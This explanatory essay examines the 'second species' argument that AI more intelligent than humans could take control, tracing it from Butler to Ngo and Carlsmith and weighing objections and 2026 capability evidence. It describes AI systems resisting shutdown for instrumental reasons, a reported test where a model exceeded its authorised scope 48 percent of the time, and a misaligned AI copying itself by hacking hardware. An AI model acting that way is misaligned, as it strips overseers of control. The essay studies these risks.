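# Human-level AI, humanity's place as the most intelligent species, and control of the future

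## The argument from humanity's position among species

Gorillas are much stronger than humans, yet their survival depends largely on human decisions, such as which forests to clear or protect and how hard to pursue poachers. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. The second species argument applies this explanation to artificial intelligence (AI). If people build AI that is more intelligent than they are, humans will be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and will lose control of their future. "Species" here means a population of capable nonhuman agents, which need not breed or share an ancestry.

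Ngo (2020) named the argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with about as wide a range of abilities as a human.) A year earlier, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had posed the question behind it in his book *Human Compatible*. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

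Reduced to its bones, the argument has four steps:

1. AI will be more intelligent than humans.
2. Humans control other species because humans are more intelligent.
3. So AI that is more intelligent than humans would control humans.
4. If the goals of that AI conflict with human goals, this would be very bad for humans.

### What the words mean

Intelligence here means the cluster of abilities to plan, learn, communicate, reason, remember and invent, not power or success. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, likewise explicitly excludes "achieving objectives" from the definition. Much of AI research has used a wider notion. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the field's standard view, on which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions serve its objectives, and defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want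 or do. Under those two definitions, step (2) is nearly a truism, because it says that humans get their way because they are good at getting their way. On the narrower meaning, step (2) is a causal claim that evidence could refute.

Human-level AI performs about as well as a capable person on most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence greatly outperforms the best humans on most of them. The argument mainly concerns superintelligence, because a single machine that only matched one capable person would not rule humanity, just as that person does not.

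An agent is a system that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of goals, though Russell uses the word more broadly to include thermostats. An agent is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers or users want. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, even against opposition. Control is the ability to direct events in some domain and correct their course when they go wrong. An actor can have power without control, as when an army can destroy a city but could never govern it. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, with or without extinction.

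Cumulative culture is the knowledge, tools and institutions that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one individual could invent. Some critics of step (2) attribute human dominance to culture rather than to the brains of individual humans. An instrumental incentive is a reason to want something, such as resources or continued operation, because it helps with almost any goal.

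### Why more intelligent AI need not control humans

Even if AI will be more intelligent than humans, and intelligence is why humans control other species, it does not follow that AI would control humans. Step (2) explains a single case, and explanations of single cases leave out the conditions that were already in place. A dropped match explains why a barn burned down, but only because the barn held dry hay and air. Intelligence likewise gave humans control in particular circumstances, of which there are at least three, and the argument depends on those circumstances holding for AI as well.

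The argument requires the AIs to have goals of their own. A system could reason better than any human but only answer questions, and its intelligence would then serve whoever asked. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo concedes that intelligence alone did not produce human success, and gives equal weight to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". Gorillas are threatened by humans because humans want land, timber and minerals, and would have little to fear from an equally intelligent species that wanted nothing.

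The machines' "goals of their own" could be goals that people wrote in badly; Russell does not suppose that machines become conscious and invent purposes. People would not have to write in a wish for power either. Carlsmith hypothesizes that agents that plan well enough and understand their situation will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power, since power helps with whatever else they pursue. The off switch is the standard illustration. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell points out that a machine with an objective has reason to prevent its own shutdown even if it places no value on staying alive, because it will fail at the objective once it is off.

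The AIs must also be able to act in the world. Early humans had hands, and could throw spears and light fires. An AI system needs some equivalent, such as robots, money, access to other computers, or people who do what it suggests. Intelligence may help an agent acquire these means, but that is a further claim about how the world would respond, and it does not follow from steps (1) and (2).

Lastly, the argument requires that humans have no advantage over AI that other species lacked over humans. This premise is the easiest to miss because the comparison with gorillas leaves it unstated. Gorillas did not design humans, own the land humans lived on or supply their food, but people will have roughly equivalent roles for the first very capable AI systems. Any of these advantages might turn out to be worth little, but the argument has to show this separately because the comparison with gorillas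 does not establish it.

Even if all three premises are true, the inference needs step (2) to hold as a general rule, not only for humans, and the rule has exceptions. Chimpanzees, for example, are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them. Step (4) is also conditional, since it covers what happens if the goals conflict but gives no reason to think they will. Someone could accept the first three steps and look forward to the result, and one of the earliest versions of the comparison comes close to that position.

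### How the argument developed

The idea is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name "Cellarius", sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. It describes machinery as a new kingdom of life that is developing far faster than plants or animals did. People keep giving machines more self-regulating power, which Butler expects to be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He predicts that man will eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

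Butler compares humans living under machines to domestic animals, while Russell would later compare them to wild ones, and this leads Butler to a different forecast. People feed horses and dogs because they have a use for them. Butler reasons that machines would likewise treat humans kindly, since they would need humans to fuel them, repair them and build their successors. He also sees that this protection would lapse once machines could reproduce without help. The letter then abruptly calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and Butler replies to anyone who objects that this is impossible that their objection shows human servitude has already begun.

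It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of this. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which reworked the earlier letter, a character warns that humans will come to rank no higher beside machines than the beasts of the field do beside humans. But Butler wrote to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872 that he meant the chapter on machines only to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.

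Alan Turing seriously applied the comparison to digital computers. Russell quotes a 1951 lecture in Manchester in which Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Russell also quotes Turing's BBC radio talk from the same year, *Can digital computers think?*, in which Turing says that even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power whenever it mattered, humans as a species would "feel greatly humbled". On this view, humans could lose first place in intelligence and still keep control. Turing thus separates steps (1) and (3), though he plainly doubted that humans would keep control for long.

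The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that the first machine to far surpass every human intellectually would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did not believe the machine would be so docile. He wrote that it would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He also used the many ways people treat animals as a rough guide to how superhuman machines might treat people, and thought that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He contrasted this with Good's proposed "Meta-Golden Rule", under which one treats inferiors as one would like superiors to treat oneself. Vinge thought the rule was a wonderful idea, but could not easily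 say what a superior being would gain by following it.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the central passage of the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1998), which claims that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. Moravec writes that placental mammals from North America wiped out nearly all the marsupials of South America within a few thousand years of the two continents joining. He argues that robots in a completely free market would do the same to humans, even without hostility, because robotic industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

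This argument differs from the gorilla comparison and supports step (2) less than it seems to. Moravec gives the placentals slightly better metabolisms and reproductive systems as well as better nervous systems, so their success is evidence that superior competitors win, whatever the source of their superiority. Moravec also allowed that humans could be an exception because, unlike the marsupials, they have governments, which can tax the robots' output and support people on the proceeds. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec 1993) had already described this arrangement in detail: only humans vote, robot companies pay for everyone's retirement, and engineers build the law into the companies' own motives. Even there, the companies study their customers closely enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers", so it is unclear how much control the vote would give people. Joy reads *Robot* as a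 forecast of eventual human extinction.

Joy's article also reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that describes humans losing control without a contest. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complex for humans to run and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. The machines need no goals of their own for this to happen. The comparison with gorillas does not fit this scenario, since gorillas never handed their affairs to humans.

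The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which contributes mainly to the last of the four steps. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so high intelligence would not guarantee that a machine had kind goals. A review of the book in *The Economist*, which Russell quotes, already used the phrase "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth". In a 2015 talk, excerpted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not switched humanity off, as they had every reason to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this better.

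Russell's gorilla problem deliberately turned the prediction into an open question. In *If We Succeed*, he argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that humans therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. He thinks the problem can be solved by building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. He says that, if nothing changes, the conflict of goals would arise because engineers give machines fixed objectives, people cannot state their preferences completely and correctly, and a sufficiently competent machine will pursue the mistaken objective.

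Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which Carlsmith lists among the works that argue from humanity's dominant position, gives a standard for judging how bad the outcome could be. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Such a catastrophe could happen even if everyone alive survived, as long as humanity permanently lost the chance to shape the future. Ngo's report, published the same year, split the argument into premises that people could dispute separately.

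### Three versions, from the strongest claim to the weakest

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, includes the argument in a list of arguments for existential risk, with objections to each. Katja Grace and two co-authors put it in deductive form. In their version, humans have a unique dominant role in nature because they are more cognitively capable than other animals. When humans and animals want the same land, for example, human wishes tend to prevail. Therefore, if another "species" surpasses humans in these abilities, humans will lose control over the future, and most of what would have made that future valuable will be lost. The final step is that AI will be that species.

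The argument makes a strong claim with little support. It omits three premises needed to justify the "therefore", and the next sentence moves from lost control to lost value without addressing what the AIs would want. If Bostrom is right that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, some very intelligent AIs would leave the future in good shape, so this step needs a premise about which goals are likely. The unqualified "will" also makes the claim easy to refute, since one plausible case of superior ability without control is enough. AI Impacts records the objection, among others, that nobody has specified which cognitive abilities count. Some clearly don't bring control, since a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over people.

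Russell lists the calculator objection among arguments that hardly merit refutation. He is right that it gives no reason to be calm about machines with far broader abilities. But it has some force against the deductive version, because that version doesn't include a premise about how broad an advantage has to be.

Ngo's version fills most of the gaps and lowers the claim. It holds that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of four things:

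1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, in that they aim at outcomes people would not want and trade off against what people do want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo's list does not mention other species. The comparison with them has become a motivation for taking the list seriously, and Ngo words it carefully. The AIs would be more capable than humans at the tasks by which humans maintain control, such as coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology. That advantage is more relevant than greater intelligence in general. Ngo makes the fourth claim depend on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them in use, and how well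 humans cooperate politically and economically.

Because the claims build on one another, the chance that all four hold is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Ngo attaches no numbers to the four factors, but someone who gave each one 80 percent would put the overall probability at about 41 percent, and someone who gave each 50 percent would put it at about 6 percent. Ordinary differences in confidence can therefore separate people who think catastrophe is nearly as likely as not from people who think it unlikely, though both could still call the chance significant.

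Ngo, who named the argument, ranks its claims by how confident he is in them. He is most confident that people will build much more intelligent AIs, next that such AIs would gain control if they were misaligned agents, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they will be agents with large-scale goals. The gorilla comparison takes this last claim for granted. Ngo adds that his reasoning about AI goals may rely too heavily on the human example, but that he does not know how else to reason about generally intelligent systems.

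Carlsmith makes the most modest claim of the three. He argues that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world, so building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". A person can act on this warning without believing that AI will probably take control. Most of the objections to the deductive version also don't refute it. Even if culture explains human dominance better than raw intelligence does, or intelligence brings control only in some circumstances, building such agents still looks like something to do carefully.

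The modest version of the argument establishes very little, because people use dangerous things, such as fire, every day. Carlsmith replies that this danger is unusual. Agents that seek power would work against the people trying to stop them, while contamination from a nuclear accident, though hard to clean up, is not trying to spread. This reply depends on what goals the AIs have, so even the modest version needs at least one of the missing premises to show anything about AI that would not also apply to nuclear power.

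Carlsmith calls the species comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that human control over other species has limits, and that it is debatable whether intelligence best explains the control humans do have. He gives more weight to the fact that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can steer the process that produces their possible successors. In a 2024 passage that AI Impacts quotes, he still describes the comparison as the most succinct argument for AI risk and says he often gives it when he has only two sentences, but he repeats that its logic is very far from airtight.

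His own estimate of the risk is based on a different argument, which has six premises and concerns power-seeking AI. He first put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. The first premise requires systems that plan, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering or persuasion. It does not require AI that is more intelligent than humans in all areas.

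## What it would mean for AI to be more intelligent than humans

An AI exactly at human level would only equal humans, so step (1) of the argument, that AI will be more intelligent than humans, requires AI beyond human level. How far beyond depends on which humans it has to surpass. A system that matched a capable lawyer, a capable chemist and a capable programmer at their own jobs would already outdo nearly every individual, because hardly anyone can do all three. But the fate of gorillas doesn't depend on humans acting as individuals. As Carlsmith points out, the most powerful human actors are groups with technology, such as countries and companies. An AI could outperform any one person and still be less capable than a research institute or an army.

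Even if one machine were only as intelligent as one person, copying and speed might give machines a large advantage over people. But this matters only if it makes sense to call a single machine more intelligent than a person, which some critics deny.

### Is there one scale of intelligence?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He says people imagine intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, that rises from a small animal to a genius and then to superintelligence. He compares this to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish rose into reptiles and mammals into humans. Biologists abandoned that ladder because every living species has an equally long line of ancestors, and Kelly thinks the ladder of minds should be abandoned too. As a test, he proposes ranking eight very different animals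 by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale. Nobody has evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, though it is much less capable than humans in many other ways.

Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, add that dogs process sounds and smells far better than people do. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that any two problem-solving procedures do equally well on average across every possible problem. They conclude that nobody can compare two minds without first saying which tasks count. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because nearly all the problems it averages over have no pattern to find, and no animal or machine will ever face them. The conclusion still holds without the theorem, as the examples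 of dogs and squirrels show.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in a column by F. D. Flam, ThePrint's *AI thinks it’s smart. Chimps may beg to differ* (2026). She likens intelligence to nobility, a folk idea that conflates several different things. Scientists who study minds measure separate abilities. In the experiments Flam describes, chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda chose between two canisters that might hold food, based on a glimpse through a window or a rattling sound. The researchers then added, removed or changed the evidence and let the animals switch. The chimpanzees weighed the new evidence against what they remembered, and stopped relying on the sight of fruit once they saw that it was only a picture. Gopnik has run similar experiments with preschool children. Researchers can use such tests to compare species on one ability at a time, but not to combine those abilities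 into a single measure.

Carlsmith replies that a quality can have many sides and still allow clear comparisons. Houses differ in many ways that can't be reduced to a single number, yet a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack. He says anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can replace it with a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a stricter rule in a footnote: an agent becomes more intelligent if it improves on at least one dimension and gets worse on none. The rule avoids any weighing of one ability against another. But if one uses it to compare species, humans are not more intelligent than squirrels, because squirrels win at acorns. Step (2), which explains human control by superior intelligence, would then have nothing to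 explain it with. So the second species argument needs the looser comparison, in which a large lead on many abilities outweighs a deficit on a few. Invented scores out of ten show how much then depends on the weights:

| Ability | Capable human | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | 6 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Planning | 6 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Persuasion | 6 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
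| Learning from few examples | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Exact recall | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| *Average of all five* | 5.2 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| *Average without recall* | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| *Average of planning and persuasion* | 6.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

System A scores higher than the human on all five abilities, so it comes out ahead however they are weighted. System B has a higher average than the human if all five abilities count equally, but a lower one if recall is left out, and no fact about System B settles which average is right. Unlike the comparison with System A, these averages also assume that a point of recall is worth the same as a point of planning, which nobody knows how to check.

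System C matters most for the argument. It is less intelligent than the human on both of the broader averages, but it is better at planning and persuasion, which people use to gain power over one another. A squirrel's memory, by contrast, helps it find acorns. The abilities that matter for control are more like the powerful tasks on Carlsmith's list, such as strategy and persuasion. Holm and Banerjee come close to saying this when they observe that by many definitions humans are not smarter than other animals but have still "conquered the world", which ought to worry the animals. If humans could do that even though dogs have a better sense of smell, an AI could do it even if humans were still better at some things.

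Step (1) should therefore be read as saying that AI will surpass humans at the abilities people use to gain and keep control, which is close to Ngo's wording. This is more exact, but step (2) would become a truism again if someone chose the abilities simply by looking at what put humans in charge. To avoid this, anyone making the argument has to list the abilities before turning to the evidence about what they do.

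Kelly might answer that nothing like System A can exist. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, and that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Machines as a class now run, lift and cut better than any human body, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. He also asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the upper limit of intelligence.

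The trade-offs are real, but they need not limit AI to human ability. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and Carlsmith argues that artificial systems escape some or all of the brain's limits. He takes the differences in ability among people and between species, and the tasks machines already do better, as signs that humans are nowhere near a ceiling. A general system also would not have to do everything itself, since it could use specialised programs as a person uses a calculator. Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, had himself granted that people call their intelligence general because it solves more kinds of problems than any other mind they have met. Breadth in that sense is a matter of degree, and an AI could have more of it than humans do.

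### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise another objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They grant that AI may become more intelligent than humans, but they think the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, which includes the capacity to reflect on one's goals. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding good means to a fixed goal. Because the premises use the word in different senses, they do not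 combine into a valid argument.

They then try to use one meaning of "intelligence" in both places. If that meaning is general intelligence, orthogonality begins to look doubtful. A human raised to care only about counting grains of sand could reconsider that goal and give it up, so a far more capable mind should be able to do so too.

Suppose instead that AI exceeds humans in instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go far better than any human and threaten no one, because they evaluate only moves on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon regard the ability to step outside a problem in this way as a mark of general intelligence. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general also decides which battles are worth fighting. If a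 machine can work out that it must stay switched on to win, they see no reason why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, agrees that the machine could consider the idea that something matters more than winning games, but he denies that it would accept it. He argues that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions. For an agent that measures value only by games won, the idea that something matters more is also false.

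Häggström uses the same reasoning to argue that reflection would rarely change a final goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might ask itself whether it should care about ecosystems instead, but its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the first AI changes its goal, and promise a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. He concludes that all intelligence counts as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample.

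Häggström admits that this argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent agent could have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what Müller and Cannon question. His reasoning would mostly fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them were enough to make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true, but will not give it a probability of zero. Even if it is true, humans might not be safe, because the true morality might recommend replacing them. He cites Bostrom's discussion of a superintelligence that learns that pleasure is all that matters and converts every available atom, including those in people, into whatever material feels the most pleasure.

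Some newer evidence bears on whether a system can step outside a problem without gaining better judgment about its aims. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed the intended scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's figures about its own products, and they don't show how much the models reflected, if at all. But Sol's behaviour looks much like that of the Go program that thinks of bribery and not of honour, and Astra's suggests that designers have some influence over such behaviour.

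This dispute matters less to the second species argument than the two papers suggest. Even if an AI wise enough to revise its goals took control for excellent reasons, as it might, humans would still have lost control. The objection therefore doesn't affect step (3), but it does bear on step (4), which says that conflicting goals would make the outcome very bad. Even there it offers limited reassurance, because humans are the one clear case of the general intelligence that Müller and Cannon describe, and they have reflected on ethics for thousands of years. That reflection has led to some legal protection for gorillas, but people still clear their forests.

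### Where AI stood at the end of 2026

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks that step (1) has already come true or soon will. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (13 February 2026), Smith acknowledges that intelligence has no single undisputed measure and judges AI by its results. By then, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved open mathematical problems and earned A grades in graduate courses, and most people can do none of these. He compares AI to a submarine, which does not swim like a fish but is faster. He accepts that AI lacks long-term memory and cannot learn continuously, but expects engineers to fix both.

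However, doing what most people cannot is a low standard for ranking AI above humans. A good chess program meets it, yet people do not consider the program more intelligent than themselves. Smith also takes his examples from the subjects in which AI is strongest, which in effect gives those subjects more weight in the comparison.

He also relies on a curve from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures how long skilled humans take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, that length was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its successor Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its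 tasks could not reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours.

In 2017 Kelly wrote that he could find no evidence of AI's performance growing exponentially on any measure. METR has since found such evidence for software tasks. But a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50 percent horizon, which few employers would accept from a person, and its horizon in software is weak evidence of how it would perform on work where it is hard to tell whether the job is done.

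AI scores rose sharply in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and humans can solve every game. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for Astra with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another.

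A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use and what information it retains (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. In one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with those two features switched on.

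The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, since every model gets the same treatment, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But no human player has to write notes or forget everything between moves, so the higher score is arguably fairer for comparing models with humans.

ARC Prize also counted moves to measure how much experience a player needs to learn. It had tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer moves than this baseline on 96 percent of levels. That is a good result against ordinary players, but it doesn't show how Astra would compare with the best ones.

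Astra's release led to claims that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it declines to call Astra AGI. When it launched its benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

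On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with the company's model Claude, and he released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines long, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified it a day later after running it through several independent checkers.

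Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his own grasp of some of the mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof, though the certificate establishes that it is correct. The evidence for the division of labour is mainly Alpöge's word, and his employer listed on the stock market that same week. Even so, a system that contributes this much to a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years is well above the best humans in at least one part of research.

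Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied two days after its release, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. He wrote that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does without training. One commenter answered that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. That is a fair objection, since a learner driver already knows what pedestrians are and how heavy objects move. LeCun's point about data is also weaker now that Astra has learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, though those games are far simpler than driving. His point about robots still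 holds, but how much it matters for control depends on whether an AI needs a body of its own or can get people to act for it.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shares some of these doubts but expects a different outcome. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he moved his forecast for AGI to 2028 or 2029, after saying in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away. In April he had named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. Smith, though optimistic about AI's abilities, conceded the first two. Smith and Hassabis therefore largely agree on what is missing, but differ over whether current AI is already human-level.

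Judged by the table, AI at the end of 2026 looks more like System B than System A. It is far better than humans at some abilities and worse than a child at others, so whether it counts as more intelligent overall depends on how those abilities are weighted. It has not reached superintelligence in the sense that step (1) requires. Among the abilities that matter most to control, the evidence of AI's ability is strong in mathematics and software but much thinner in political and military strategy, which have no benchmark comparable to ARC-AGI-3.

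### Whether AI is a "species"

Smith's title uses the phrase "type of thing", and Carlsmith writes of "agents". Both avoid the word "species", which fits AI badly. On the usual biological definition, the members of a species can breed with one another, and AI systems do not breed. They also do not share a body or a line of descent, and two models from rival companies may have no common ancestor. It is not obvious what would count as one individual, because one model can run on thousands of machines at once, with a different harness on each. For example, the 62.7 and 99.9 percent scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model.

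Biologists also use the word "species" loosely, since they sort bacteria into species even though bacteria reproduce by dividing. But the second species argument does not depend on the word. Replacing "species" with "a class of agents" leaves each of its four steps as strong or weak as before. Carlsmith says that his caution about creating agents much more intelligent than humans would apply in similar ways to new biological agents, even human ones. Genetically altered people with vastly greater abilities would belong to the human species by any biological test, but they could still leave everyone else in the gorillas' position.

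So the members of the class must surpass humans at the abilities that bring control, and humans must not direct what they do. The second condition determines how to classify cases such as large companies, which are also more capable than any individual. Carlsmith counts companies and nations as human because they consist largely of people, whose abilities limit them and whose values guide them. A company in which AI systems made all the decisions would no longer count as human, even if its name and legal status stayed the same.

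The word "species" is also misleading because people picture the members of a species as being on the same side, with a common interest in beating their rivals. AI systems could displace humans even if they had nothing in common and some of them competed with each other. Humans never agreed to displace the gorillas, and they fought one another throughout the period in which they did it.

Humans could also fare better if some very capable systems had goals that suited them, because those systems would be allies against the rest. Gorillas have never had an ally from another species as capable as humans. Kelly expects machine minds to differ from one another at least as much as they differ from human minds. If he is right, AI would not be a single competitor, and humans might rank below some of these minds, equal others and work alongside many more.

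## How copying and speed change the comparison

The first AI system to match a capable human would be outnumbered by billions of them. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo imagines a modern human dropped into the stone age to show how little a single mind can do. That person would know far more science than anyone else alive, but Ngo very much doubts that they could take over the world. They could be in only one place at a time, could not travel or send messages quickly, and could easily die in an accident. They would also find almost no infrastructure, so even if they knew how to make steel, they would have no mine or furnace and nobody to work them.

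Software escapes most of these limits. Training a deep-learning system takes far more computing than running it, so anyone who has trained one has enough computing to run many copies. Ngo expects that a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could copy itself thousands of times by buying or hacking the hardware. He says intuitions about a "single AGI" become outdated only at this point, when the phrase "second species" becomes more appropriate. The comparison with gorillas also depends on numbers, since one human alone in the forest would not threaten gorillas as a species.

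The duplicates in Ngo's example are already superintelligent, but the number of copies could matter even if they were not. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. With enough hardware, human-level AI could produce the first two forms without any single copy being cleverer than a person.

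The comparison with gorillas would be weaker if AI outranked humanity through speed and numbers alone. Humans differ from gorillas mainly in the quality of their thinking, and a million gorillas thinking a hundred times faster would presumably still not build a sawmill. A closer precedent would be a small country beside a much larger and busier one. Small countries are often at a disadvantage, but many keep their independence.

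### What software can do that people cannot

Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, and the next scientist takes just as long. A company with a trained model can run a second, equally capable copy as soon as it has a machine for it. No human organisation can copy its best people. It may hire one outstanding chemist, but it has to fill its other posts with whoever else is available.

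Speed is harder to measure. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip can run at about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of metres per second, while optical signals between machines travel at 300 million metres per second, about a million times faster.

Neither ratio measures how fast a machine thinks. A chip does very little in one cycle, and a brain makes up for slow neurons by using about 100 billion of them at once. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or a piece of one). Forecasts of thinking speed are therefore much lower than the hardware ratios. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid progress,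 forecasts 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second, by the end of 2027. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, which would make 500 words a second nearly 80 times human speed.

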